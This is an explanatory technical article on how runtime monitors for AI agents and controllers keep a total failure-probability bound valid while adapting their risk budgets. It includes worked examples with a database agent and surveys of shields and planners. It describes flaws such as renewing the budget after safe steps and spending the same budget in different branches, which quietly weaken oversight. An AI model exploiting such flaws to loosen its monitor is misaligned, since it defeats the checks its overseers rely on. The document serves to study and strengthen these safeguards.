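# Keeping a cumulative risk bound valid when an AI monitor adapts its budget

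## What does a monitor with a risk budget do, and what does it promise?

A runtime monitor is software that checks each action an AI system proposes before it takes effect, then permits it, blocks it or replaces it with a safer one. Researchers call such a monitor a *shield* when it uses a model of the environment to judge the actions. Classical shields aim for absolute safety by blocking every action that could later lead to a bad state. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such a shield may block most actions if most of them carry some tiny chance of harm.

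The designer accepts a small probability of failure for the whole run, say 1%, and the monitor allocates it across the steps. The *risk budget* is the part of that probability still available from the current step onward. An adaptive monitor revises the budget during the run, so a low-risk stretch can leave more room for a risky step later. It is not obvious that the 1% bound still holds after many revisions.

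### The loop

For example, a software agent might look after a business's customer database through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to do things like read a record, run a query, delete a table or email a customer. One run lasts 1,000 calls. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface appeared irreversible. That figure is approximate because Anthropic's own model classified each call without the surrounding session. At that rate, the run would include about eight irreversible calls.

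The run fails if, in any of its 1,000 calls, the agent permanently deletes data the company needed or sends customer data to someone with no right to it. A clumsy query or a badly worded draft does not count as a failure. The *total failure probability* is the probability that the run fails.

Suppose the agent is some way into its work and 0.6% of the original 1% remains. The monitor then goes round this loop:

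1. The agent proposes a call, for example emailing invoices to forty customers.
2. The monitor estimates the probability that this call causes a failure, in light of everything it has seen so far. Say the answer is 0.1%.
3. It compares the estimate with the budget. Here 0.1% fits within 0.6%.
4. It permits the call and takes 0.1% out of the budget. This amount is the *charge*. If the estimate had not fitted, the monitor would have imposed the *fallback*, the safest behaviour available: refuse the call, restrict the agent to reading, and wait for a person.
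5. The call runs and the monitor observes the next state. An executed action together with the state that follows it is one *transition*. The budget now stands at 0.5%, and an adaptive monitor may revise that figure using what it has just observed.

Most of this machinery already exists for AI agents. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a security layer for tool-using agents that intercepts every call before it reaches the environment and checks it against running totals. These totals are counts of calls and tokens, not probabilities of failure. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reads the agent's plan, with each irreversible step flagged, before any tool runs and gives it a risk score between 0 and 1.

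*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to estimating the probability that the loop needs. It records past runs of an agent, reduces each state to a few yes-or-no facts (the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen), and learns a Markov chain from the counts, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. At runtime the monitor looks up the probability that the run stays safe from here on and intervenes when it falls below a threshold. On simulated household tasks, halting the agent whenever that probability fell below 0.9 cut unsafe outcomes from 40.63% to 2.60%, but task completion also fell, from 59.38% to 10.42%. Warning the agent and letting it replan gave 14.07% unsafe outcomes and 47.74% completion. The lookup took under 50 milliseconds, so a monitor can have a risk estimate in time to use it. The estimates may not be reliable, though, because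 Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 recorded runs, and by their own analysis, certifying a chain in this domain takes at least 530. ProbGuard also doesn't track the risk already taken, so its threshold is the same at step 900 as at step 1.

*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the clearest early example of the full loop with a budget, a planner for a driving truck. At every cycle, the planner looks for a manoeuvre whose risk fits the remaining budget, and brakes to a stop if it finds none. It counts against the budget both the risk of a collision at the next step and the risk of a collision during an emergency stop begun from there. Because a truck can hit something while braking, the monitor must keep enough budget to cover the risk of its own fallback. Refusing a database call is usually almost riskless by comparison, though stopping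 halfway through a migration can lose data. The numbers below treat refusal as riskless.

### What the monitor knows, and when

The *history* at a given step is everything observed up to that point, and the monitor's decision may depend on all of it. Sometimes the decision must depend on more than the current state. Heck and colleagues give an example in which a shield can safely permit a certain action only if the agent took the safer of two options earlier.

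The *conditional risk* of a step is the true probability that the step fails, given the history and the permitted action. In symbols, with $H_{t-1}$ for the history before step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action,

$$r_t = P(\text{failure at step } t \mid H_{t-1}, a_t).$$

The monitor sets a charge $c_t$ based on an estimate of $r_t$, because it never observes $r_t$ itself. For now, we assume that the charge is always at least as large as the conditional risk.

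The charge must also be *predictable*, in the technical sense that the monitor fixes it from the history and the proposed action, before the outcome of the step is known. For example, a charge of 0.1% set before the invoices go out is predictable, but not if the monitor later cuts it to zero because the invoices reached the right people.

One more term does most of the work in the mathematics. A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value, given the history, is never above its present value. It may go up on a particular step, but not on average. The budget supplies an example with two outcomes. Define a quantity that equals the remaining budget as long as nothing has failed and jumps to 1 when something does. Before the invoice email it stands at 0.006. With probability 0.001 the email causes a failure and the quantity becomes 1; with probability 0.999 it does not, and the quantity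 becomes 0.005. The expected next value is

$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.005 = 0.005995,$$

just under 0.006, as the definition requires. Now suppose the true risk was 0.3% and the monitor still charged 0.1%. The expected value is then $0.003 + 0.997 \times 0.005 = 0.007985$, which is above 0.006, and the property is gone. It matters because a non-negative quantity that starts at 0.01 and never rises on average can reach 1 in at most 1% of runs.

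### Three promises that sound alike

"The risk stays below the limit" can mean at least three things, and people who write about monitors do not always specify which.

A risk budget can mean a limit on the risk of each step, so that no permitted call has a conditional risk above, say, 0.01%. Such a limit doesn't bound the total risk unless something also limits the number of steps. If the steps are independent and each carries the full 0.01%, the probability of at least one failure is $1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$ over 1,000 steps and about 63% over 10,000.

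*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, shows this confusion in recent work. It gives the agent a budget for tool calls, tokens, time and risk. The first three are true budgets because each call uses some up. The "risk budget" is a cap on the probability that a write action breaks the rules, and taking one action doesn't reduce the risk allowed for the next.

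Looking further ahead does not solve this problem by itself. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks whether, after the proposed action, some course of action keeps the chance of a violation over the next several steps below a threshold. To keep the computation manageable, it ignores the risk the agent took to reach its present state. With a threshold of 10%, an agent could take an action with a 9% chance of a violation, avoid the violation, and then be allowed to take the same risk again. The chance of at least one violation across the two actions is 17.2%.

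The promise can instead be about the long-run failure rate, which is the number of failures per step averaged over a long period. This measure suits a fleet of vehicles or a service that never shuts down. It is a poor fit for a single run in which one failure is already too many, because an agent that wipes the database on its first call and never fails again has a long-run failure rate of zero.

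The remaining meaning is a limit on total failure probability: the chance of any failure, from the first step to the last, is at most 1%. Huang and colleagues have a formula that shows how this differs from a limit that accrues with time. They bound the probability of a collision within $T$ steps by

$$\rho_0 + \delta T,$$

where $\rho_0$ is a fixed allowance and $\delta$ is a further allowance that arrives with every step. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives a limit on the total for a task. Setting $\rho_0 = 0$ gives an allowance per million steps, and that bound weakens as the run goes on. At 1% per million steps it reaches 100% after a hundred million, when it no longer excludes anything.

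For the database agent, the limit on the total matters most, and it is the hardest of the three to enforce. A monitor can enforce a per-step limit by looking at one step, but to enforce a limit on the total, each decision has to account for everything the monitor has already permitted and may permit later.

### The fixed share

The simplest way to make that connection is to use the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The events need not be independent. If two of them can happen together, the sum counts the overlap twice, so any error is an overestimate.

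A monitor can divide the permitted total $\alpha$ equally among the $T$ steps and permit an action only if its conditional risk is at most $\alpha/T$. For the database agent, a total of 1% over 1,000 calls allows 0.001% per call. The bound holds however the agent reacts to events. The risk at step $t$ is at most $\alpha/T$ given any history, so its average over all histories is also at most $\alpha/T$, and the risks of the $T$ steps add up to at most $\alpha$.

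This scheme requires the length of the run in advance. For a run with no fixed end, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) suggests shares that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, such as $6\alpha/(\pi^2 (t+1)^2)$ for $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, which add up to $\alpha$. The drawback is that later steps get very little of the budget. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the first step gets about 0.6%, the tenth 0.006%, and the thousandth less than a millionth of one per cent.

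The union bound itself usually overstates the total risk very little. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) derives the two extremes. If no two failures can occur together, the sum of their probabilities is exact. If all $N$ failures are the same event, the true probability is only $1/N$ of the sum. For independent failures, the sum is very close to exact. For example, a thousand steps at 0.001% each have a true total of 0.995%, against a bound of 1%.

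The main waste comes from making the shares equal. Suppose that 992 of the agent's calls are reads with a risk of one in a million each, and the other eight are emails to customers at 0.1% each. The reads add up to about 0.1% and the emails to 0.8%, so the whole run would fit within the 1% budget. But with equal shares of 0.001%, each read uses a tenth of its share and each email needs a hundred times its share, so the monitor blocks all eight emails. The agent finishes without sending the invoices, even though nine tenths of its budget is unused.

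Control engineers have long known about this problem. Ono and colleagues illustrate it with a racing driver who may hit the wall with probability at most 0.1% over the whole race. A good driver goes close to the wall at the corner, where this saves time, and stays well away from it on the straight, where it would save none. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, also criticise shares fixed in advance, because a vehicle gets the same allowance whether the hazard is far away or right beside it. Equal shares are still used because they are easy. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) describes them as conservative but keeps them for one part of its risk because they leave the planner with fewer variables to optimise.

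Unequal shares are just as valid if they are fixed before the run and sum to no more than $\alpha$. If we knew in advance that calls 112, 340 and six others would send the emails, we could give each of those eight calls 0.1%. But the agent chooses its actions during the run, partly based on what it finds in the database, so nobody knows at the start which calls will send emails. The monitor therefore has to move budget between steps during the run.

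Once the monitor revises its budget, the argument for the fixed share no longer applies as it stands, because that argument adds up numbers that are the same in every possible run. The amount available at step 600 now depends on what happened in the previous 599 steps, including the fact that none of them failed.

A monitor must keep the probability of any failure over the whole run at or below a fixed total $\alpha$. At each step, it uses the history and the proposed action to set a predictable charge no smaller than the conditional risk, and it permits the action only if the charge fits the budget. After the transition, it computes a new budget from everything it has observed. Which rules for computing the new budget keep the failure probability within $\alpha$, whatever the agent proposes and however it reacts to what it sees? How much of that guarantee remains when the monitor has only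 estimates of the conditional risk?

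## When may the monitor spend its budget again?

The proof for an adaptive monitor must allow the charges to depend on what has happened so far. A short proof does this by using the fact that a run can have only one first failure.

### Why the conditional risks add up

Treat a run as over once it fails. Its first failure comes at one particular step, so the total failure probability is the probability of a first failure at step 1, plus that of a first failure at step 2, and so on. To fail first at step $t$, the run has to reach step $t$. Once it is there, the probability of failing, given the history and the permitted action, is the conditional risk $r_t$. Averaging over all histories and adding up the steps gives

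$$P(\text{any failure}) = E\Big[\sum_{t\ \text{reached}} r_t\Big].$$

In words, the total failure probability equals the expected sum of the conditional risks over the steps that the run reaches.

The steps need not be independent. The agent can react to every result, so the risk at step 600 can depend on everything in the previous 599 steps. Suppose the database agent searches for unpaid invoices. In half of all runs it finds some and sends a mailing, which has a 0.8% risk of failure. In the other half it sends nothing. If nothing else can go wrong, the expected sum of the step risks and the total failure probability are both 0.4%.

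The formula is exact, unlike the union bound. Take two independent steps with a 10% risk each. Every run reaches the first step and 90% reach the second, so the formula gives the true risk, $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 19\%$. The union bound gives 20%, because it also counts the second step's risk in runs that have already failed. The gap is larger when failures cluster in time. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, criticise separate limits for each time step for this reason. If a gust blows a vehicle out of its lane, the vehicle may stay outside for ten steps. Adding up the ten probabilities counts one accident ten times, while the sum of conditional risks counts it once, because the run ended when the vehicle left the lane.

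Now bring in the charges $c_t$. Suppose that the monitor fixes every charge before it sees the outcome, that every charge is at least as large as the conditional risk, and that the charges in any single run never add up to more than $\alpha$. Then

$$P(\text{any failure}) = E\Big[\sum r_t\Big] \le E\Big[\sum c_t\Big] \le \alpha.$$

This is the central result, and it holds whatever the agent proposes. It also explains why a charge has to be predictable. If the monitor cuts a charge after a good outcome, the charge no longer covers $r_t$, because the risk was there before anyone knew the outcome.

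The last step of the proof keeps the charges within $\alpha$ in every run. This is stricter than necessary, because the failure probability depends only on the average of the charges over runs. A monitor can therefore let the charges exceed $\alpha$ in some runs, as long as the average stays within $\alpha$.

### A test for a single step

A monitor acts one step at a time, so it needs a condition that it can check one step at a time. Let $B_0 = \alpha$ be the budget at the start and $B_t$ the budget after step $t$. A rule for updating the budget is valid if $B_t$ never falls below zero and, at every step,

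$$r_t + (1 - r_t)\, E[B_t \mid H_{t-1}, a_t, \text{step } t \text{ safe}] \le B_{t-1}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected next value of a quantity that equals the remaining budget before a failure and 1 after it. The inequality is therefore the condition for this quantity to be a supermartingale.

The bound follows in two lines. The quantity starts at $\alpha$ and never rises on average, so its expected value at the end of the run is at most $\alpha$. It equals 1 in every failed run and is at least 0 in the others, so that expected value is also at least the probability of failure. (For a run with no fixed end, the same conclusion is a simple case of Ville's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a high level.)

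The test applies to one step at a time, so a monitor can use different rules to update its budget at different steps, as long as each update passes.

### Subtracting the charge

The plainest update is the one in the monitor's loop, $B_t = B_{t-1} - c_t$. Dropping the subscripts and writing $B$ for the old budget, the left-hand side of the test becomes

$$r + (1-r)(B - c) = B - (c - r) - r(B - c).$$

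Both subtracted terms are at least zero when the charge covers the risk and fits the budget, so the result is at most $B$.

This is enough to let a monitor move unused shares to later steps. Suppose a plan sets aside 0.5% for emailing the invoices, but at that step the monitor estimates the risk at 0.1%. It charges 0.1%, and the remaining 0.4% is free for any later step. The 0.4% was planned but never charged in any run, so using it elsewhere keeps the sum of the charges within $\alpha$.

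Subtracting charges as it goes also lets the monitor permit all eight invoice emails that equal shares blocked, along with the 992 reads, and finish with about 0.1% of its 1% left. The monitor doesn't need to know in advance which calls will send emails. However, subtraction doesn't ensure that the budget goes to the most useful actions. If the agent proposes an action with a 0.9% charge early on, too little could be left for the emails.

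### What a safe step earns

After a safe step it is tempting to give the charge back, because the risk evidently did no harm. Imagine a monitor with an allowance of 1% that renews the allowance whenever a step turns out safe. If the agent uses the full allowance each time, the probability of at least one failure over 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The one-step test shows the mistake at the first step. The budget is 1% before that step, but the expected value afterwards is $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 1.99\%$, almost double.

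Out of 10,000 runs, a total risk limit of 1% allows 100 failures. A first step with a 1% risk uses all of them, leaving no budget for the 9,900 runs that survive. If those runs are each allowed another 1%, 99 more will fail, bringing the total to 199. The monitor only observes runs that have survived so far, so within any one of them, renewing the budget appears to add nothing to the total risk.

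A safe step does earn something, just much less than the charge. Take a budget of 5% and a charge of 1%. Out of 100 runs, five may fail. One fails at this step, on average, which leaves four failures to spread over 99 surviving runs, and 4/99 is 4.04%. With $p$ for the charge, the new budget is

$$B' = \frac{B - p}{1 - p}.$$

If the true risk is exactly $p$, the expected value after the step is $p + (1-p)B' = B$, so the quantity is a *martingale*, a supermartingale with no slack. If the true risk is lower than $p$, the expected value is lower too. A monitor that gives every safe outcome the same budget can't set that budget higher than $B'$ without further information about the risk.

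Rearranging the formula shows the size of the refund:

$$B' = (B - p) + pB'.$$

The new budget is larger than plain subtraction would leave, by the charge multiplied by the new budget. Here that is 1% of 4.04%, or 0.04 percentage points. Renewal restores the whole percentage point, which is about 25 times too much.

Rescaling at every step amounts to a limit on a product. Since $1 - B' = (1-B)/(1-p)$, the budget stays at or above zero as long as

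$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_t) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Rescaling leaves slightly more budget than subtraction, but the difference hardly matters when the total is small. After eight emails at 0.1% each, ignoring the reads, the database agent would have 0.204% left with rescaling instead of 0.2%. The difference is noticeable at large totals. With a limit of 50% and steps of 10%, rescaling permits six steps instead of five.

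A planner that keeps the same risk limit after surviving a risky action can exceed that limit in total. In *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) lower the limit after each action because the outcomes that did not happen also count towards the total risk. In one of their examples, the limit is 60% and an action leads to failure half the time. An agent that survives the action once has a budget of $(0.6 - 0.5)/0.5 = 20\%$, so it is not allowed to repeat it. If the limit stayed at 60%, the agent could repeat the action, and the total risk would be 75%. Their planner estimates future risk with a learned predictor, and they acknowledge that they lose the formal guarantee as a result.

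### Deciding before the coin lands

Rescaling gives the same budget to every safe outcome. There may be good reason to allow more risk in some states than in others, which is also valid if the monitor decides in time.

Suppose the total risk budget is 5% and a fair coin flip takes the run to state A or state B. Each state has a useful action with a 10% risk. Permitting the action only in A, or only in B, adds $0.5 \times 10\% = 5\%$ to the total risk, which fits the budget.

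Now suppose the monitor waits until the run reaches A or B before deciding. In A, it calculates that the run had an even chance of getting there, so the action adds 5% to the total, and it permits the action. In B, it does the same calculation and also permits the action. The agent therefore takes a 10% risk either way, and the total is 10%.

This mistake is harder to spot than renewal because the log of any single run would show only one action, with its risk correctly recorded as 5%. The monitor has spent the same 5% twice, but in different runs. More branches make the problem worse. With 20 equally likely states, each has a 5% chance of occurring, so the same calculation would permit certain failure in all 20. Heck and colleagues prove that revising a shield at every step can cause the same problem even when each version of the shield is safe.

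The dependence between branches also increases the computation needed for planning. The best action in one state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy, including states the run may never visit. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, say this is why earlier algorithms needed strong heuristics or handled only relatively small problems.

To avoid double spending, the monitor assigns a budget to each possible next state before it sees which one occurs. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability and with failure counted as 1, must not exceed the present budget:

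$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid H_{t-1}, a_t)\, B(s') \le B_{t-1}, \qquad B(\text{failure}) = 1.$$

Before the coin flip, the monitor can assign 10% to A and nothing to B, 5% to each, or 8% to A and 2% to B. This is the one-step test written out state by state, so it needs no new proof. Rescaling is the special case in which all safe states get the same amount.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) turns this rule into a working shield. It assigns every state a safety level, which is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses the safety levels of the states that might follow. The shield allows the choice only if the probability-weighted average of those levels is no higher than the current level. An unsafe state always has level 1, so its full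 probability counts toward the average.

The proof works by induction on the number of steps. From a safe state, the probability of failing within zero steps is zero, which is no higher than the level. If the probability of failing within $n$ steps is no higher than the level in every state, then averaging over the possible next states gives the same result for $n + 1$ steps. In simulation, the learning agent stayed within its limit throughout training in all the test environments. One was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states and a 1% limit on the probability of meeting the ghost during an episode of up to 1,000 steps.

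The method requires knowing the transition probabilities that affect safety, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a strong assumption. It is especially strong for the database agent, because nobody can list every reply a query might return, let alone put a probability on each. A monitor could sort the replies into a few groups, such as "the command will change fewer than 100 rows" and "the command will change 100 or more rows", and assign a budget to each group. If it can't put probabilities on the groups, it can still rescale, which requires knowing only the risk of the step itself.

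### The reserve for the fallback

So far the budget only had to stay at or above zero. That isn't enough if the fallback carries its own risk, because the monitor might reach a state where the remaining budget doesn't cover even the safest available behaviour, and whatever it does next will break the bound.

Let $b(s)$ be the probability that the run still fails if the monitor imposes the fallback in state $s$ and keeps it until the run ends. In every possible next state $s$, the budget must be at least $b(s)$. This minimum is the reserve, and the monitor can spend only the budget above it.

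Suppose the database agent is about to start moving customer records to a new table, and the remaining budget is 0.35%. The first command has a risk of 0.1%. Once the move has begun, stopping it has a 0.3% risk of losing records. Allowing the first command would leave a budget of 0.25%, which is too small to cover the risk of stopping. The monitor must therefore refuse the command, even though the command's own risk is well within the budget.

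With a larger budget, say 0.6%, the monitor could permit it. That would leave 0.5%, with 0.3% held in reserve and 0.2% available for the rest of the move. Once the move is complete and stopping is harmless again, the monitor can spend the reserve too. The monitor never charged the reserve, so releasing it is not a refund.

Assigning budgets by state can allow a command that subtraction would block. Suppose the budget is again 0.35%, but stopping is dangerous in only one of ten equally likely states after the command and harmless in the other nine. Subtraction leaves 0.25% in all ten, which is too little for the dangerous one. But the monitor can assign 0.3% to the dangerous state and about 0.24% to each of the others. The average stays within 0.25% and every reserve is covered, so the command can go ahead.

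Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the reserve into their shield. For each state, they compute an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and no safety level may be lower than that bound. They use a variant of value iteration because the standard method approaches the true probability from below, so stopping it early would make the reserve too small. They also require that, in every safe state, at least one action keeps the average of the bound over the next states no higher than its current value. The agent therefore always has a permitted action.

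By contrast, the memoryless shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* can let the agent reach states where the shield's limited guarantee no longer holds.

The lowest achievable risk is the right reserve only if the monitor can carry out the behaviour that achieves it. A monitor that can only refuse calls must reserve enough to cover the risk of refusing them, even if a skilled database administrator could finish the job at a tenth of that risk.

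### Replacing the plan

A planner that has worked out how it will act until the end of the run doesn't need a separate budget, because it can use the remaining risk of its current plan instead. In *RAO*, Santana, Thiébaux and Williams call this the execution risk and derive it for agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings.

If the planner keeps to one plan, the remaining risk is a martingale once failed runs count as 1, meaning that it rises and falls as new information arrives but its average doesn't change. Wang and Gros prove the corresponding statement about the probability of staying safe. If the planner replaces its plan only with one whose conditional risk is no higher than the old plan's current risk, replacements cannot raise the remaining risk. The remaining risk is then a supermartingale, and the total risk stays within that of the first plan.

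The word "now" is easy to get wrong. Suppose the first plan has a total risk of 1%, and the first query reveals one of two equally likely situations. If the records are in good order, the plan's remaining risk is 0.2%. If they are a mess, it is 1.8%. The rule lets the planner continue at 1.8% in the second case, which looks odd next to a promise of 1%. But the promise concerns the run as seen from its start, and the original 1% already included the bad case. The rule also forbids the planner from going back up to 1% in the good case, which looks harmless. If the planner did that, the total would be

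$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 1.8\% = 1.4\%.$$

A planner that solves its problem again with the original limit makes this mistake every time it has good luck. As in the coin flip example, it decides after seeing the outcome.

#### Safety over a whole mission

Wang and Gros developed the rule for *model predictive control*, a method in which a controller plans ahead at every step but carries out only the first action of each plan. These controllers often limit the probability of leaving the safe region separately for each time step. Wang and Gros instead limit the total failure probability, which is the probability of leaving the region at any point in the mission.

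They allow a small loss at each replanning. The new plan must be at least $\gamma$ times as safe as the old plan now is, where $\gamma$ is 1 or slightly less, and the losses multiply. If the first plan is safe with probability $S_0$ and the mission lasts $N$ steps, the whole mission is safe with probability at least

$$S_0\, \gamma_1 \gamma_2 \cdots \gamma_{N-1}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the guarantee doesn't weaken, and the rule is the same as the one above. In the paper's example, the first plan is 98% safe, and ten replannings at $\gamma = 0.99$ lower the guarantee to 88.63%. Setting the factors in advance has the same drawback as equal shares. The proof still works if the planner chooses each factor as it goes, provided the product of the factors can never fall below a floor set at the start.

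In 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded, far above the guaranteed minimum of 88.63%. Most of that margin arises because the controller draws a large sample of possible disturbances and accepts only a plan that stays safe under every one, which is much stricter than the limit requires. The simulation is therefore consistent with the bound but can't show how tight it is.

Replanning also maintains the reserve, because the old plan always meets the condition for a new plan and the controller can keep it if it finds nothing better. Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) achieves this similarly for nonlinear systems, by shifting the old plan forward one step and adding a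 last action that keeps the system inside a chosen end region.

Wang and Gros's result requires a controller that knows the probabilities governing the system, measures the state exactly, and plans all the way to a known end of the mission. They also treat the old plan's present safety as a known number in the proof, but their algorithm estimates it by simulation. A planner that overestimates the old plan's remaining risk could accept a new plan that is too dangerous.

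#### Systems that run without a fixed end

*Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (Bartos, Didier and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a controller that runs indefinitely but plans only a limited time ahead. At every step, the controller optimises both its next action and its plan for reacting to future disturbances. For each future time, the new plan must be at least as likely to meet the safety limit as the old plan is, given the disturbances so far. If the first optimisation problem has a solution, all later ones do too, and the system meets the safety limit with the required probability as it actually runs. The full algorithm assumes a linear system, independent Gaussian disturbances and an exactly measured state, but the replanning argument also covers nonlinear systems.

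Their test shows how much the replanning rule can matter. The task was to keep a room above 21°C with at least 70% probability at each time step while spending as little as possible on heating. An earlier method guarantees this only if random errors develop independently of the optimisation. The researchers broke that independence by letting the method optimise its reactions during the run. At the worst time step, the room was warm enough in 0.0% of 5,000 simulated runs. Two versions of the new method reached 69.4% and 69.7% at their worst steps, which is within sampling error of 70% for 5,000 runs.

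This guarantee is weaker than that of Wang and Gros in that it limits the probability of a violation at each time step, not over the whole run. To bound the total risk of failure, a monitor can use the same comparison between plans but has to apply it to the risk over the whole remaining run.

Bartos and colleagues also point out that, when the new plan is compared only with the old one, a limit can stop constraining the controller. If the old plan is now certain to violate the limit at the present step, the required probability drops to zero, so that limit allows any action. Similarly, under a limit on total failure, the rule accepts any new plan once the current one is certain to fail, because no plan can be worse. The bound still holds, because the first plan's risk already included such cases. But few designers would want an agent to act without restriction when failure looks certain,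 so a monitor should have a separate instruction to choose the safest option in those cases.

The main difficulty with the database agent is that there is no complete plan to compare. A language model usually decides on its next call after reading the result of the last one, so the monitor can't compute the risk of everything the agent might still do. The monitor fully controls only the fallback. If it treats the fallback as the current plan, the replanning rule rejects anything riskier, and the agent can do almost nothing. The monitor therefore needs an explicit budget above the reserve, which it can update by subtracting charges, by rescaling, or by assigning amounts to the possible next states.

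## How do existing planners, shields and agent runtimes manage the budget?

Existing systems mostly use one of these updates. They differ in what they count against the budget, what happens when it runs out, and whether the limit covers the whole run or something narrower. In several of them, a small change to the update weakens or breaks the bound.

### Dividing the risk in advance

In the simplest case, a planner fixes the whole plan before the run starts. Ono and colleagues' p-Sulu Planner does this for vehicles such as small automated aircraft. In their main example, a passenger wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford via a scenic area while avoiding a storm and a no-fly zone. The passenger accepts a 1% chance that the flight misses one of its goals and a 0.0001% chance that it enters a forbidden area.

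The planner chooses the route and the division of each limit together, which Ono and colleagues call *risk allocation*. A larger share at some point lets the aircraft pass closer to the hazard there. If position errors follow a normal distribution, the aircraft's average distance from the boundary must be at least

$$\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)\,\sigma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the share, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the position, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A share of 0.1% requires 3.09 standard deviations, and a share of 0.001% requires 4.26. Cutting the share a hundredfold therefore widens the margin by only 38%. It costs little to take risk away from the open parts of the route and give it to the part near the storm.

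The shares stay fixed after departure and add up to no more than the limit, so the union bound is enough to prove the guarantee. The proof assumes that the aircraft follows a linear model with normally distributed errors. If no allocation meets the limits, the planner returns no plan. It also can't use anything the aircraft observes during the flight.

Barbosa and Löfberg recompute the shares during the run. At every step, their controller makes a new plan, choosing the shares together with one of several precomputed rules for reacting to disturbances. Optimising both at once is normally intractable, so they contribute an approximation that standard solvers can handle. The shares within each plan add up to at most the limit, but the limit covers only the steps of that plan, and the next plan starts with the full limit again. Reading it as a guarantee about the whole run would be the renewal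 mistake.

Huang and colleagues calculate how large that mistake can get. Suppose a designer allows a total risk of $\alpha$ over $T$ steps and gives each plan of $N$ steps a proportional share, $\alpha N/T$. Every new plan can spend its whole share on its first step, the only step the planner carries out, so the risks can add up to $\alpha N$ over $T$ steps. With 25-step plans and an intended total of 1%, they could add up to 25%.

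### A budget that grows with time

Their own design is Risk Budget RHC (receding-horizon control, or replanning at every step). This is the truck planner that deducts the risk of both the next step and a possible emergency stop from its budget. After each deduction, it adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the budget. If no plan fits the budget and the truck has to brake, the planner deducts nothing for the stop because it already did so one step earlier.

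Unlike a reserve, this charge is never released, so Risk Budget RHC uses up budget at every step on emergency stops the truck may never make. In return, the planner only needs to cover the risk of stopping averaged over everything the truck might observe next, not the risk in the worst next state.

The planner calculates the risk of the next step cautiously, without counting on any new observation. For later steps, it can optimistically assume the most likely observations. A poor assumption can only make the planner divide the budget poorly, but doesn't affect the proof, because the planner recalculates the risk of each step before taking it.

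Huang and colleagues prove a bound of $\rho_0 + \delta T$, where $\rho_0$ is the starting budget and $\delta$ is the amount added after every step. The bound already counts these additions, so if $T$ is known, they release a fixed total on a schedule rather than renew the budget. For the database agent, the monitor could start with 0.2% and add 0.0008% with each of the 1,000 calls. The total is still 1%, and no early action can use more than a fifth of it. But the eighth invoice email would have to wait until about call 860.

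Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a real truck, with $\rho_0$ at 0.001% and $\delta$ at 0.0001%. With those settings, the bound after 1,000 steps is about a hundred times the starting budget.

The researchers measured collisions in a simulation where a bus-sized vehicle had to get past another one turning left at a junction. The limit was 1%, with $\delta = 0$. Over 1,000 trials, Risk Budget RHC collided in 1.0%. A planner that renewed its limit at every step collided in only 0.1%, because it was cautious in practice and the scenario had just one risky event, so renewing the limit didn't lead it to take more risk. A planner that relied entirely on the optimistic shortcut collided in 1.5%. That is weak evidence that it broke the limit, since a true rate of 1% would produce 15 or more collisions in about 8% of such experiments. The researchers also drew the other vehicle's movements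 from the same model that the planner used, so the test checks the risk accounting but not whether the risk estimates would hold on a real road.

In a harder scenario with three vehicles, the limit was one in a million. No planner had a collision in 1,000 trials, but a failure rate 3,000 times the limit could also have produced that result. The trials do show that Risk Budget RHC was less cautious than the planner with the renewed limit, because it achieved a 9.6% lower value of the driving objective that both planners minimise.

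### Shields with a recovery policy

Shields often protect agents during *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. In RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli train two policies at once. The task policy pursues reward, and the recovery policy minimises the probability of ever violating the safety rule. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield calculates the probability that the run will ever fail if the recovery policy takes over immediately afterwards. If that probability is below the current step's share of the limit, the shield permits the action; otherwise, the recovery policy acts. This check counts future risk, so the shield can block an action that is harmless in itself but leads somewhere the agent can't safely leave.

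RECREG limits the probability that a run fails. Its main theorem holds for any task policy. If the recovery policy on its own would keep the failure probability below the limit, and the shares add up to no more than the limit, then the shielded agent also stays within the limit.

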